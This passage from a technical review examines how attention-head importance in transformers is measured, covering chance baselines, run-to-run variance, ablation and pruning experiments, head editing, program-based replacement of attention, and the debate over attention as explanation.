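and the expected folded score is about 0.5 + 0.80τ. With 50 object tokens and 150 background tokens, τ is 0.047 and a random head scores 0.538 on average. With four times as many of each, it scores 0.519. An encoder that cuts pictures into smaller patches could therefore have a lower index simply because chance contributes less.

This calculation assumes that the tokens are independent, but neighbouring patches often receive similar amounts of attention. If the 200 tokens were equivalent to only 10 independent object tokens and 30 independent background tokens, the expected score for a random head would be 0.585, the same as the average of the windowed models. The figures of 10 and 30 are invented, but the example shows that we can't tell whether a score of 0.585 is above chance without measuring the baseline.

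A suitable baseline would pair each attention map with the object outline from a different picture. This keeps the smoothness of the attention and any tendency to favour the centre, where photographers often put objects, but removes the connection with the objects in the picture. If a head scored almost as well with the wrong outlines, its score would mostly reflect position. He and colleagues recomputed the index on three other sets of images, including charts, and full attention ranked above windowed attention each time. The ranking is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one dataset, but a bias from folding or from the blocks would appear in every dataset.

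Folding also means that the index does not measure head diversity. If all heads have an AUROC of 0.6, the index is 0.6. If half have 0.6 and half have 0.4, it is still 0.6, although only the second model has some heads that favour objects and others that favour the background. And because the researchers fold each picture's score before averaging, a head that favours objects in half the pictures and the background in the rest scores as high as a consistent one. They report separately that heads keep the same preference across pictures.

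During training, the full-attention encoder's index fell from 0.627 at step 2,000 to 0.604 at step 10,000, while its average score on 20 image tasks rose from 21.5 to 40.4. The share of middle-layer heads that favoured objects fell from 92% to 76%, so the heads became more varied in which side they favoured while the index fell. Of the nine designs that He and colleagues trained, the index ended lower than it started in eight and unchanged in the other.

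Across eight encoders of different designs at step 8,000, the index had a correlation of 0.86 with average performance on 22 tasks (exact permutation test, p = 0.008). Eight different scores can be arranged in 40,320 ways, so the smallest possible p-value did not limit the test. However, each design had only one training run, and the correlation was weaker at step 10,000 (0.66, p = 0.077), where the scores for one task had not been corrected for a formatting error. Average attention distance did about as well as the index. Across all nine designs, the paper's final image scores have a rank correlation of 0.83 with the index and 0.90 with distance. The advantage of full attention could therefore come from how far the heads can attend, with no special role for separating objects from background.

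### Errors from runs and errors from prompts

To compare designs, researchers need several training runs of each and several prompts or pictures per run. The two kinds of repetition reduce different errors. If there are R runs with P prompts each, the standard error of a design's average index is

SE = √(σ²_run / R + σ²_prompt / (RP))

Here σ_run is the standard deviation between runs after removing noise due to prompts, and σ_prompt is the standard deviation between prompts within a run. The table uses invented values of 0.04 for σ_run and 0.10 for σ_prompt.

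| Training runs | Prompts per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.041 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.024 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 0.023 |
| 9 | 100 | 0.014 |

Using 100 times as many prompts barely reduces the error, because nearly all of it comes from differences between runs. Tripling the number of runs reduces it far more. A researcher who treats the 300 prompts from three runs as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.10/√300 = 0.006, a quarter of the correct value.

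The formula assumes that each run gets its own prompts. If all runs share the same 100 prompts, any tendency of those prompts to raise or lower the index affects every run and doesn't average out. Sharing prompts still helps when comparing two designs, because effects common to both cancel in the difference.

The first term of the formula cannot be estimated from a single run. In the controlled pair of vision encoders, for example, the observed gap in the SHS-Index is 0.029. If retraining changes the index with a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 0.014, and the gap is about twice that. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the gap is about as large as its standard error. A few more runs of both designs would settle this, but they would take a lot of computing, since He and colleagues report a computing budget of about 100,000 GPU-hours.

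### A procedure for comparing sizes and designs

The first step is to give every model the same passages. Different tokenisers will split these into different numbers of tokens. One solution is to merge tokens into words before computing the index, by adding the attention a word's pieces receive and averaging the attention they give. The attention maps for a passage then have the same dimensions in every model. For a base model and its tuned version, the main comparison should use identical plain text, and a second one can add the chat format. Special start tokens need the same treatment in all models, and the attention sink's weight should be reported separately from the index.

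Text length matters even when all models are given the same text, because it determines what counts as a high score. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) simulated random attention to find the weight it would exceed only 1% of the time. This threshold was 0.72 for a context of 4 tokens, 0.35 for 8 and 0.16 for 16. A threshold from a study with short texts would therefore miss most heads in a study with long ones.

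An index that uses a maximum or an effective number of heads needs adjusting when the models have different numbers of heads. To compare a model with 32 heads per layer to one with 12, a researcher can repeatedly draw 12 heads from each layer of the 32-head model, compute the index for each draw and compare the average with the 12-head model's index. Plotting the index against relative depth also helps, since an overall average can hide a change confined to the middle layers.

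With grouped-query attention, the draws should take whole groups where possible, because heads that share keys are not independent. A measure based only on the keys would rate such heads as identical, even if their learned queries differed. *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* avoids this by comparing the combined effect of queries and keys, so differences between queries still count. Reporting diversity within and between groups separately would show whether a low value comes from sharing.

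To test the effect of shared keys, researchers should compare models that differ in nothing else. Raschka notes in an online guide to attention variants that the 2023 paper that introduced the design built grouped models from multi-head checkpoints. Researchers could convert one model in this way, train both versions further on the same data, and add the same noise at the same place in each. They could then plot the actual changes in attention and in the output against several noise strengths. This would test the 5,800-fold difference much more cleanly than comparing models from different vendors.

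Each design also needs its own null baseline. An untrained model with the same heads, windows and shared keys shows what the architecture produces before learning, but this is not always enough. *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020), a study of models trained on protein sequences, tried random model weights and training on shuffled sequences. Neither baseline produced any attention weights above the study's threshold, so the study instead shuffled the trained model's attention weights within each row. This tests only whether the attention falls on the right tokens.

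Weight-based indices also need a baseline with a realistic structure. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) replaced each head's value-output product with random numbers that had the same mean and spread as the products in its layer. In GPT-2 XL, 5 of 1,200 random matrices passed the test for a head that links related words, compared with 250 trained heads. In five other models, no random matrices passed. Chance therefore probably doesn't explain most of the trained heads that passed. But a real value-output product has far fewer independent directions than a random matrix of the same size, so the product of two random matrices with the shapes of the head's value and output matrices would be a stricter baseline.

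Training runs should be paired as far as possible, with the same data in the same order. Using the same seed for both designs does not guarantee this. In an early version of *Choosing the Number of Attention Heads from Intrinsic Dimension* (2026), models with 10 and 32 heads used different numbers of random draws to initialise their weights, so the same seed gave them different batch orders and the runs in the paired test were not actually paired. The fix was to give the data order its own random generator and check that the batches matched.

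The result to report is the difference between the two designs after subtracting each one's baseline, with an interval based on variation between training runs. With the invented values above, a 95% interval for the difference extends about 0.09 on either side with three runs per design, and about 0.04 with nine. A difference is safer than a ratio here because the ratio depends heavily on the baseline. The controlled vision encoders score 0.106 and 0.077 above 0.5, a ratio of 1.4. If the true baseline for both were 0.57, they would be 0.036 and 0.007 above it, and the ratio would be about 5, but the difference would still be 0.029.

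## Whether highly scored heads matter when removed or replaced

Researchers test whether a model depends on its highly scored heads by changing those heads and measuring the effect. The result depends on what they replace a head's output with and whether they let the rest of the model adjust.

### Three definitions of importance

Ablation importance is the most direct definition. Multiply a head's output by a mask ξ, which is 1 in the intact model, and measure how much the loss L rises when the mask is 0:

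ablation importance = L(ξ = 0) − L(ξ = 1)

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with its average over many texts. Suppose one entry of a head's output is 10 on half of all texts and 12 on the rest. Zero ablation changes it by 10 or 12, but mean ablation changes it by only 1. Later layers have learned to work with a value near 11, so zero ablation can hurt the model's performance even if the difference between 10 and 12 carries no useful information. Mean ablation removes only what varies from text to text, so it can't show that a head matters if the head's role is to supply a constant. The average may also be a value that the head never produces, so some researchers use the head's output on another text (resample ablation).

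Ablating every head separately takes one run per head. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, used a cheaper estimate that scores all heads in one forward and one backward pass:

gradient importance = average over texts of |∂L/∂ξ|

The derivative at ξ = 1 is the rate at which the loss changes as the head's output is scaled. The absolute value is essential because training can scale a head's output through its output matrix, so by the end of training the plain average of the derivative should be close to zero for every head. With the absolute value, a head scores highly if it affects the loss on individual texts, whether it helps or harms. The estimate can still fail for large changes, such as removing the head. If the loss on a text is (1 − ξ)², the slope at ξ = 1 is zero, but removing the head by setting ξ to 0 raises the loss from 0 to 1.

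The third definition is survival under learned pruning. Voita and colleagues gave each head a gate that multiplies its output, and continued training the model with a penalty on open gates:

training objective = loss + λ · Σ P(gate is open)

During training, each gate takes random values between 0 and 1, with some probability of being exactly 0 or 1. This makes the penalty smooth enough to train on. Nearly every gate ended up almost always open or almost always closed. A larger λ closes more gates, and the heads that stay open longest count as the most important.

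### Two ways for an ablation to go wrong

Even zero ablation is easy to get wrong. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that tried to remove one of GPT-2-small's heads by setting 64 entries of an attention layer's output to zero. But the output matrix has already mixed the heads together by that point, so the code removed a slice of all 12 heads' combined output. The correct method sets the head's 64 entries to zero before the output matrix is applied. Across the model's 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and the methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

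The measured effect of removing or replacing a head also depends on the choice of outcome. Huang's main task was to complete a repeated sequence of four words. GPT-2-small got 99.5% right, so removing or replacing a head could make the model much less confident without changing its answers. The model got nothing right on addition, the comparison task, so accuracy could not fall. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which can change in both cases.

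Huang chose the five most important heads on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 nats on average, compared with 0.03 nats for randomly chosen heads. A drop of 0.41 nats cuts the word's probability by about a third. However, the five heads were not clearly more important for copying than for addition (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger repeat). The heads that matter most for a task are also not necessarily the ones with the matching role. Three of the five are in the first layer, which cannot contain induction heads because an induction head relies on information that an earlier head has moved.

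### Pruning experiments from 2019 and 2020

Michel and colleagues studied BERT and an English–French translation model with 16 heads per layer. They removed the 96 self-attention heads in the translation model's encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, one at a time. Only eight removals changed the BLEU score significantly, and four of those improved it. The largest fall was 0.53 from a baseline of 36.05. Most layers also worked adequately with a single head, but BLEU fell by at least 13.5 points when only one head was left in the last layer linking the output to the source sentence.

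Removing heads together did much more damage than removing them individually. When Michel and colleagues removed heads from the whole model in order of gradient importance, they could take out about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance dropped noticeably. Beyond that it fell sharply, even though more than 90% of the encoder's heads had looked dispensable when removed individually. The gradient order also worked better than ordering the heads by their individual ablation effects.

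Voita and colleagues removed far more heads. Their English–Russian encoder stayed within 0.15 BLEU of the full model with 10 of its 48 heads, and on film subtitles, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU. Heads with positional and syntactic roles were among the last removed. With 17 heads left, every role the researchers had identified was still present. With fewer, some positional heads also began to track syntax, so pruning changed some of the roles it was being used to rank.

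Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, removed heads at random and continued training. Their translation models lost at most 0.15 BLEU with 60% of heads removed, and BERT lost less than one percentage point of average accuracy with half removed. They also compared keeping more heads in the layers that earlier work had called important with keeping more in the other layers. Keeping more in the important layers scored higher at three of five pruning levels and lower at the other two. The gaps were 0.13 to 0.40 BLEU, while repeated random choices of heads typically differed by about 0.2 BLEU.

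This test chose heads at random within each layer, so it concerns only a head's location. A layer can be important because of two or three of its heads. To see whether the choice of individual heads matters, one can compare these results with those of Voita and colleagues, who used the same language pair and number of training sentences. The table gives the change in BLEU from each study's own full model.

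| Heads kept, out of 144 | Learned gates (Voita and colleagues) | Random removal, then training (Budhraja and colleagues) | Trained from scratch at this size (Voita and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | +0.02 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| 58 | −0.24 | −0.61 | −0.65 |
| 36 | −0.54 | −1.14 | −1.04 |
| 26 | −0.70 | −1.85 | −1.19 |

In the last three rows, random removal reduced performance at least twice as much as learned gates did. The studies differ in training details, and gates close gradually, which may do less damage than removing heads all at once. Still, the choice of heads seems to matter somewhat, even when the others can adapt. Random removal followed by training was no better than starting with a small model, so the surviving heads gave little advantage.

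### Fixed heads and adapting heads

The 2019 and 2020 results seem to conflict because the experiments measured importance under different conditions. Suppose two heads each contribute 0.5 to a total that should be 1, and the loss is (1 − total)². Removing one head while the other stays fixed raises the loss by 0.25, so the removed head's importance is 0.25. If training continues after the removal, the second head can double its contribution and bring the loss back to zero, so the removed head's importance is 0.

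Removing heads can do much more damage when the model is not retrained. *Commutator-Based Symmetry Analysis Identifies Replaceable Attention Heads in Transformers* (Thornton, 2026) reports that removing 20 random heads from GPT-2-small without retraining raised perplexity from 43.5 to 152. Budhraja and colleagues removed 72 of BERT's 144 heads with little loss of performance because they then trained the model for ten more rounds. The remaining heads' weights changed by similar amounts in every layer, so no small group of heads seemed to compensate for the removed ones.

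The fixed condition is the right one for studying how an existing model produces its output. The adapting condition shows whether a task needs a given number of heads, or whether a particular head has a function that the others cannot learn. A head that is essential in the fixed condition can be dispensable once the model adapts.

### Why removing one head can understate its role

Ablation with fixed weights can underestimate the importance of heads that do the same job. If either of two heads can supply all the information needed, removing one changes nothing, so single-head ablation gives each an importance of zero, even though removing both causes the full drop in performance. Testing pairs would reveal the redundancy, but GPT-2-small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and larger groups are far more numerous.

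Heads can also compensate without any training, because later layers can compute something different even when the weights are fixed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that switching off one attention layer while a model recalled a fact increased another attention layer's effect on the answer. *Interpretability in the Wild* had already found backup heads in GPT-2-small that behave similarly.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for individual heads in Pythia-1B. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the score of the correct next token without passing through later parts of the model. If the direct effect is 1.0 but ablating the head lowers the score by only 0.6, later parts have made up the other 0.4. On a million tokens of text, the paper found partial repair for many heads in later layers.

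It is also easy to attribute a weak result to compensation. In *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026), removing the six heads that a new score ranked highest for each of two classes lowered a classifier's F1 (a measure of accuracy) by 0.014 and 0.009. The paper suggests that other heads compensated, but the removed heads might equally have contributed little in the first place. Comparing the heads' direct effects with the change in output would help to distinguish these explanations.

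A lack of effect is even harder to interpret. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ranked the 324 heads of Geneformer, a model of gene activity, by how well their attention matched known links between genes. Making attention uniform in the top five or ten heads left the model's score for predicting the effects of altering genes at 0.704 or 0.703, which the paper counts as no effect. It concludes that the relevant information is spread across the network. But silencing the feed-forward parts of three layers also left the score at 0.704, so this score may be too insensitive to show what any component does, much like Huang's addition task.

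### Removing attention sinks

If a sink head is mostly inactive, removing it should have little effect on accuracy. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* by ranking heads by their average weight on the start token. In Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, removing any one of the highest-scoring heads hardly changed accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The effect of removing low-scoring heads varied more, and some removals lowered accuracy considerably. The score is therefore better at identifying heads that are safe to remove than heads that matter. It was also less reliable in early layers. In Gemma and Qwen, many low-scoring heads in these layers were dispensable, while in Llama, removing heads from some high-scoring early layers reduced accuracy.

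The researchers then removed many high-scoring heads at once, without retraining. The table shows the results before and after removal. The first two results use the pruning ratio in the second column, and the mathematics results use a ratio of 12.5% for every model.

| Model | Pruning ratio | Average multiple-choice accuracy | Perplexity | School mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8% → 64.1% | 10.2 → 11.3 | 39.2% → 26.3% |
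| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6% → 69.4% | 10.2 → 13.6 | 71.5% → 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.3% → 63.1% | 7.7 → 20.6 | 49.1% → 44.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9% → 64.3% | 17.3 → 19.9 | 86.1% → 31.7% |

Pruning these heads more than halved Qwen3-4B's accuracy in mathematics, although the model hardly seems to use them if judged by multiple-choice accuracy alone. A worked solution takes many steps, so small errors can accumulate. The ranking of pruning rules also depends on the outcome measured. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rule based on weights and activations gave a much lower perplexity than the sink rule (10.8 against 20.6), but also a lower multiple-choice accuracy (57.2%).

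Removing a head permanently also assumes that it is inactive on every kind of text. Sandoval-Segura describes earlier work on a head in Llama-2-7B whose removal affected the loss on either code or encyclopedia articles, but not both. Sandoval-Segura therefore chose a new set of heads to remove for each input. On average, this method could remove more than 12% of heads while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original.

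### Pruning and memorised text

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, used learned gates but kept all the model's weights fixed. The training objective penalised open gates and any rise in loss above the full model's. The method closed the gates on 729 of GPT-2-XL's 1,200 heads. Perplexity on held-out text from the same source, Wikipedia, fell from 10.08 to 9.16. Removing 729 random heads raised it to 146.82, averaged over five draws. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 374 chosen heads lowered perplexity from 6.90 to 6.73, while random removal raised it to 17.20.

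A model may be able to do without most of its heads on a given kind of text if the right ones stay, even when the remaining heads cannot adapt. Perplexity probably improved because the gates adapted the model to Wikipedia, since choosing among 1,200 switches is itself a form of training. When the researchers trained the gates on passages from novels instead, the gates selected a different set of heads and removed fewer. A gate therefore measures a head's importance for the text used to train the gate.

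The pruned models also reproduced far less of their training data. Given 32 tokens from a test passage, GPT-2-XL could reproduce the next 32 exactly for 5,540 passages before pruning and 473 afterwards. Removing heads at random reduced the number further, to 330, but it did so by ruining the model. The paper lists the same random-removal counts for GPT-2-XL when 558 heads are removed as when 729 are, so at least one set may be wrong.

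A single wrong token is enough to fail a test of exact reproduction. A model that gets each token right 95% of the time reproduces about 19% of 32-token passages, if errors are independent. A modest loss of confidence could therefore stop a model from reproducing most memorised passages without much effect on ordinary prediction. This fits the finding that the gap between the scores of the top two tokens halved on memorised text, from 7.68 to 3.86, but fell only from 2.02 to 1.76 on other text.

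Pruning also changed the remaining heads' attention. On memorised text, average entropy per head rose from 1.27 to 3.53. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro argue that removing low-entropy heads cannot explain the rise, because their objective did not use entropy. But the gates could still have removed mostly low-entropy sink heads. If all the removed heads had zero entropy and the others had not changed, the average would have risen to 3.24. Removing low-entropy heads could explain most of the rise but not all, so some of the surviving heads must have spread their attention more widely. This means a head's entropy in the full model may differ from its entropy in the pruned one.

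### Editing heads linked to a concept

The experiments described so far measured general performance. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) tested whether heads selected for a concept affect that concept in particular. Every token in a model's vocabulary has a vector that the model uses to calculate the token's score. To find heads for countries, the researchers measured how much of the variance in each head's output a combination of the vectors for country names could explain. They then reversed the sign of the highest-ranked heads' outputs.

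In Mistral-7B, reversing eight heads, or 0.8% of the total, clearly reduced accuracy on quiz questions whose answer was a country. Accuracy on other questions fell more slowly as more heads were reversed. Reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant effect. Reversing heads chosen by a simpler method, the average score they gave to country names, reduced accuracy equally on both kinds of questions.

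The researchers used the same approach to reduce offensive text. Reversing 32 heads cut the number of toxic responses by 34% on one set of prompts and 51% on another. With random heads, the median change was a rise of 13% on the first set and a fall of 5% on the second. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that describes pictures, reversing 16 heads almost eliminated colour words from captions, while the captions kept more than 80% of their original quality score. Multiplying the output of 32 heads by five raised the number of colour words by more than 60%.

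The reversal result is strong evidence that the selected heads can influence the concept, but weaker evidence that the model needs them, because reversing a head's output is a larger change than removing it. If a head adds 1 to the score for "France", removal lowers the score by 1 and reversal lowers it by 2. The method also selects heads whose outputs point towards the relevant words, so some effect on those words is almost guaranteed. The smaller decline in other abilities is more informative.

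The selectivity has limits. In LLaVA, reversing the 16 heads chosen for reading house numbers reduced accuracy on handwritten digits to 12% of its original level, while reversing the heads chosen using the digits themselves reduced it to 28%. This makes sense if both tasks use the same heads for numbers. But reversing heads chosen for satellite images, which have little to do with road signs, also reduced recognition of traffic signs to 61%.

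### Replacing attention with programs

Instead of removing a head, one can replace its attention map with the map that a proposed explanation predicts. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write short Python programs for this purpose. The program-writing model saw examples of a head's attention on simple stories and wrote a function that takes a sentence and returns an attention map. It then revised the function once after seeing its best and worst predictions. The researchers scored each program by intersection over union:

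IoU = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

Here A is the real attention map, Â is the program's map, and the sums run over all pairs of tokens. Because each row adds up to 1, IoU = o / (2 − o), where o is the average overlap, the share of attention that the two maps place on the same tokens. An overlap of 0.6 gives an IoU of only 0.43.

For each head, Hayes and colleagues picked the best program from the whole library, including those written for other heads. They report a mean IoU of 69% for GPT-2-small, 74% for TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% for Llama-3B, equivalent to overlaps of about 0.82, 0.85 and 0.88. The appendix gives lower means for GPT-2-small and TinyLlama-1.1B, 61% and 67%. In GPT-2-small, the best program was written for a different head in 96% of cases, and the programs written for each head averaged 46%. This suggests that many of the good fits come from a few general patterns rather than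 from the language model working out what each head does.

The researchers then inserted the programs' maps into the models, starting with the best fits. With 25% of heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average. Each head kept its value and output matrices, so the programs replaced only the choice of where to attend.

They compared this with two controls. In the first, they gave each head a program from the wrong category, and perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before 10% of heads had been replaced. In the second, they set the same heads' outputs to zero. In GPT-2-small and Llama-3B, zeroing was worse than using the correct programs no matter what share of heads was changed. In TinyLlama, it was no worse until about a quarter of the heads had been zeroed. On question-answering tests, zeroing and the correct programs gave nearly the same results until about half of GPT-2-small's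 heads and a third of TinyLlama's had been changed.

Hayes and colleagues infer that the heads with the best fits were largely attention sinks. A program that always attends to the first token is easy to write and describes a sink head well. If a head puts 0.84 of its attention on the first token, which is the average in Llama-3.2-1B, this one-line program has an IoU of 0.72. Such a head also writes little, so replacing it accurately has much the same result as deleting it, and a high fit can mean that there was little to explain.

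Sinks would also explain why the wrong programs did so much damage. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on a sink with a value vector of length 0.1, and the rest on ordinary tokens with value vectors of length 2. Its output has a length of at most 0.29. A wrong program that puts all the attention on one ordinary token increases this to 2, so the head now adds a large irrelevant vector. The wrong-program control therefore shows that the model is sensitive to bad attention maps, but it doesn't show that the model needed the head. Deleting the head is a better test of whether the model needed it.

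Even deletion may be too weak a baseline. A program for a sink head preserves the small constant vector that the head usually writes, whereas deletion removes it. Mean ablation would also preserve that vector, so if the programs still did better than mean ablation, their advantage would have to come from how attention changes with the text.

Thornton provides an example of heads that are easy to replace but whose removal harms the model's predictions. Seven heads in GPT-2-small have an average attention map that depends almost entirely on the distance between tokens. Replacing all seven with fixed patterns raised perplexity by 2.5%, but excluding one borderline head reduced the rise to 0.3%. Removing heads of this type raised perplexity about as much on average as removing heads that respond to content (2.75% against 2.89%), so the model uses them even though their function is simple.

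### How well the measures predict importance

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compares several scores. The patching score is the effect on the answer of inserting a head's output from one prompt into another. The brain score is the similarity between a head's outputs and recordings of human brain activity. The researchers removed heads in order of each score and measured how much further accuracy fell than when they removed heads at random.

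*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) scores heads using attention maps alone. A head's score is the entropy of the position of its largest attention weight, plus half the information it shares with each of the other heads in its layer. This is odd for a pruning rule, because a head that duplicates others scores higher and is more likely to be kept. The paper's general definition would subtract the shared information.

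| Measure | Model | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Patching score (*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*) | Language models | Up to 42.6 points more accuracy lost than with random removal, at 12.5% of heads |
| Brain score (same study) | Language models | Up to 12.8 points more than random, at 24.5% of heads |
| Learned gates (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro) | GPT-2-XL | Perplexity 9.16 after removing 61% of heads, against 146.82 at random |
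| Size of output relative to the layer (Sandoval-Segura) | 14 models from three families | Best of 12 scores for finding removable heads in 8 models, and in the top three in 13 |
| Entropy and shared information (Bouchaffra) | GPT-2-small | Perplexity 33.4 after removing 20% of heads, against about 38.0 at random and 28.4 intact |
| Closeness to a fixed positional pattern (Thornton) | GPT-2-small | Rank correlation of about 0.4 with ablation importance |
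| Match with known gene links (*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*) | Geneformer | No effect from altering the top heads |

The rows use different models and outcomes, so their numbers can't be ranked against each other. But the strongest results come from the patching score and the gates, which already involve changing heads and observing the model. Predicting one intervention from another is easier than predicting it from an attention map. Among the measures that require no intervention, the size of a head's output is the most consistent. Bouchaffra's score beat random removal only at higher pruning rates, and at rates below about 12% random removal was sometimes better. Bali and colleagues found that a head's stability across training runs is at most weakly linked to its importance.

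Heads with concentrated attention can be important or unimportant. In translation encoders, Voita and colleagues found that heads with a large average maximum weight also tended to contribute most to the output, according to a method that traces a prediction back through the network. The main exception was the first-layer head that attends to rare words. But they left out the end-of-sentence symbol, a likely sink, when calculating the maximum. In current language models, concentrated attention often just reflects a sink. Gupta and colleagues compared two equally concentrated heads and found that they differed greatly in importance.

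## Whether head measures explain or predict model behaviour

A head that matters on average may still not explain a particular answer. Suppose a model labels a film review as negative, and one of its heads puts 0.8 of its attention on the word "waste". That weight alone does not show that the model chose the label because the review contains "waste". The table lists what else has to be true for that explanation to hold.

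| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The head reads a lot from the position of "waste" | The value vector there may be close to zero |
| The vector at that position mainly describes "waste" | Earlier layers may have moved in information from other words |
| The model uses the head's output for this answer | Later layers may ignore it or get the same information elsewhere |
| Attending elsewhere would have changed the answer | Many attention patterns may lead to the same answer |
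| The head does the same thing in other texts (needed only for predictions) | The head may have several jobs |

Value-weighted attention helps check how much a head reads, and ablation helps check whether the model uses the head's output. Researchers have disagreed more about the other assumptions.

### A dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attending to different words would change a model's answer. They used small models built on a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer took a weighted average of the vectors, and a classifier turned the average into an answer. The tasks included judging film reviews, recognising diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions.

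"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as the gradient of the output with respect to that word. In a recurrent network classifying film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37. In a simpler model, where each vector depends only on its own word, it was about 0.65. The recurrent network therefore seems to cause much of the disagreement by mixing information from the whole review into every word's vector.

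They then changed only the attention weights. In one negative review, the trained model attended strongly to "waste", but weights that favoured "was" gave the same prediction of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Shuffling that review's weights at random changed the prediction by a median of 0.006. In many other texts, they found weights that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01, even though their Jensen–Shannon divergence from the originals was near the maximum of 0.69 nats. The clearest exception was hospital notes that the model classified as showing diabetes, where a few words carry strong evidence.

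Such alternatives are easy to find partly because the classifier reduces its input to one number. Suppose it would give a score of −5 from one word's vector alone and −4.2 from another's, before converting the score to a probability. Moving all the attention from the first word to the second changes the predicted probability from 0.007 to 0.015, which is within the limit. If the scores were 0 and 0.8, the same move would change it from 0.50 to 0.69. A confident prediction can therefore stay almost the same even when the attention moves to a different word.

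Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that an explanation is not false just because another one exists. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights separately for each text, without checking whether any trained attention layer would produce them.

"Attention is not not Explanation" first tests a baseline that forces attention to be uniform. On two news datasets, this lowered F1 by less than 0.01. The paper drops those datasets from its later tests, because shuffling attention can hardly matter when the model doesn't need it. On the diabetes notes, uniform attention lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706. The paper also compares eight models trained from different seeds to see how much attention varies without adversarial training. It already varied a lot for notes without a diabetes diagnosis, which makes the adversarial changes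 there less striking.

They then trained complete adversarial models to match the original model's predictions while attending differently. On film reviews, one such model attended very differently from the original, with an average divergence of 0.615 nats, but performed just as well, with an F1 of 0.905 against 0.902.

However, the adversarial weights were less informative about the words. Wiegreffe and Pinter used several sets of attention weights to guide a simple model that processes each word without its context. The table gives the F1 scores.

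| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the best guide on three datasets and almost tied for best on the fourth. The adversarial weights were worse than uniform ones on both sets of film reviews, probably because the adversarial LSTM moved information about the review into whichever words it attended to. Its attention would then show where the network stored the evidence, but not which words supplied it.

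The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their results should worry anyone who wants attention to give the one true account of a decision. They defend using attention for plausible explanations, which make sense to a reader but may not describe how the model reached its answer, so plausibility isn't enough to support the claim about "waste".

Later work found that the result depends on the task and the training. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same adversarial training did not produce different attention on question answering and inference tasks, although alternatives may still exist. In *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), LSTMs also trained to fill in masked words were harder to manipulate. On a newsgroup task, making attention uniform lowered such a model's accuracy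 by 76 points, compared with 10 for an ordinary LSTM.

### What carries over to transformers

As with the classifier, a transformer head's attention weights can change without changing its output. For a text of 179 words, the average length of the long film reviews, keeping the classifier's single score fixed leaves 177 independent ways to vary the weights. Keeping a transformer head's 64-number output fixed still leaves at least 114. Some of these changes may be tiny, since no weight can fall below zero. But the head's output need not match exactly, because later layers may ignore part of it.

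Information also mixes between tokens in transformers, and the problem is probably worse than in the LSTM models. The LSTM models have one attention layer after the encoder, whereas each transformer layer moves information between tokens before the next layer processes it. Masked-word training may help keep a vector close to its own word in BERT. GPT-style models learn to predict the next token instead, and preserving the current one is less useful for this.

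The size of the effects in LSTM models doesn't carry over to transformers. In the LSTM models, everything the classifier receives passes through one set of attention weights. Changing one head in a transformer leaves the other heads and the residual stream in place, so an unchanged answer may only mean that the head wasn't needed. On the other hand, a language model assigns a probability to each of tens of thousands of tokens, and keeping all of these fixed is harder than keeping a single number fixed.

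### Many ways to match brackets

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, asked how much attention can vary when a transformer solves a task perfectly. Their models read a string of brackets of several types, nested up to a fixed depth, and predict the next bracket. After "([]", the only closing bracket allowed is ")". The intuitive solution is to attend to the most recent unclosed bracket, and earlier researchers had found attention maps that resemble this pattern.

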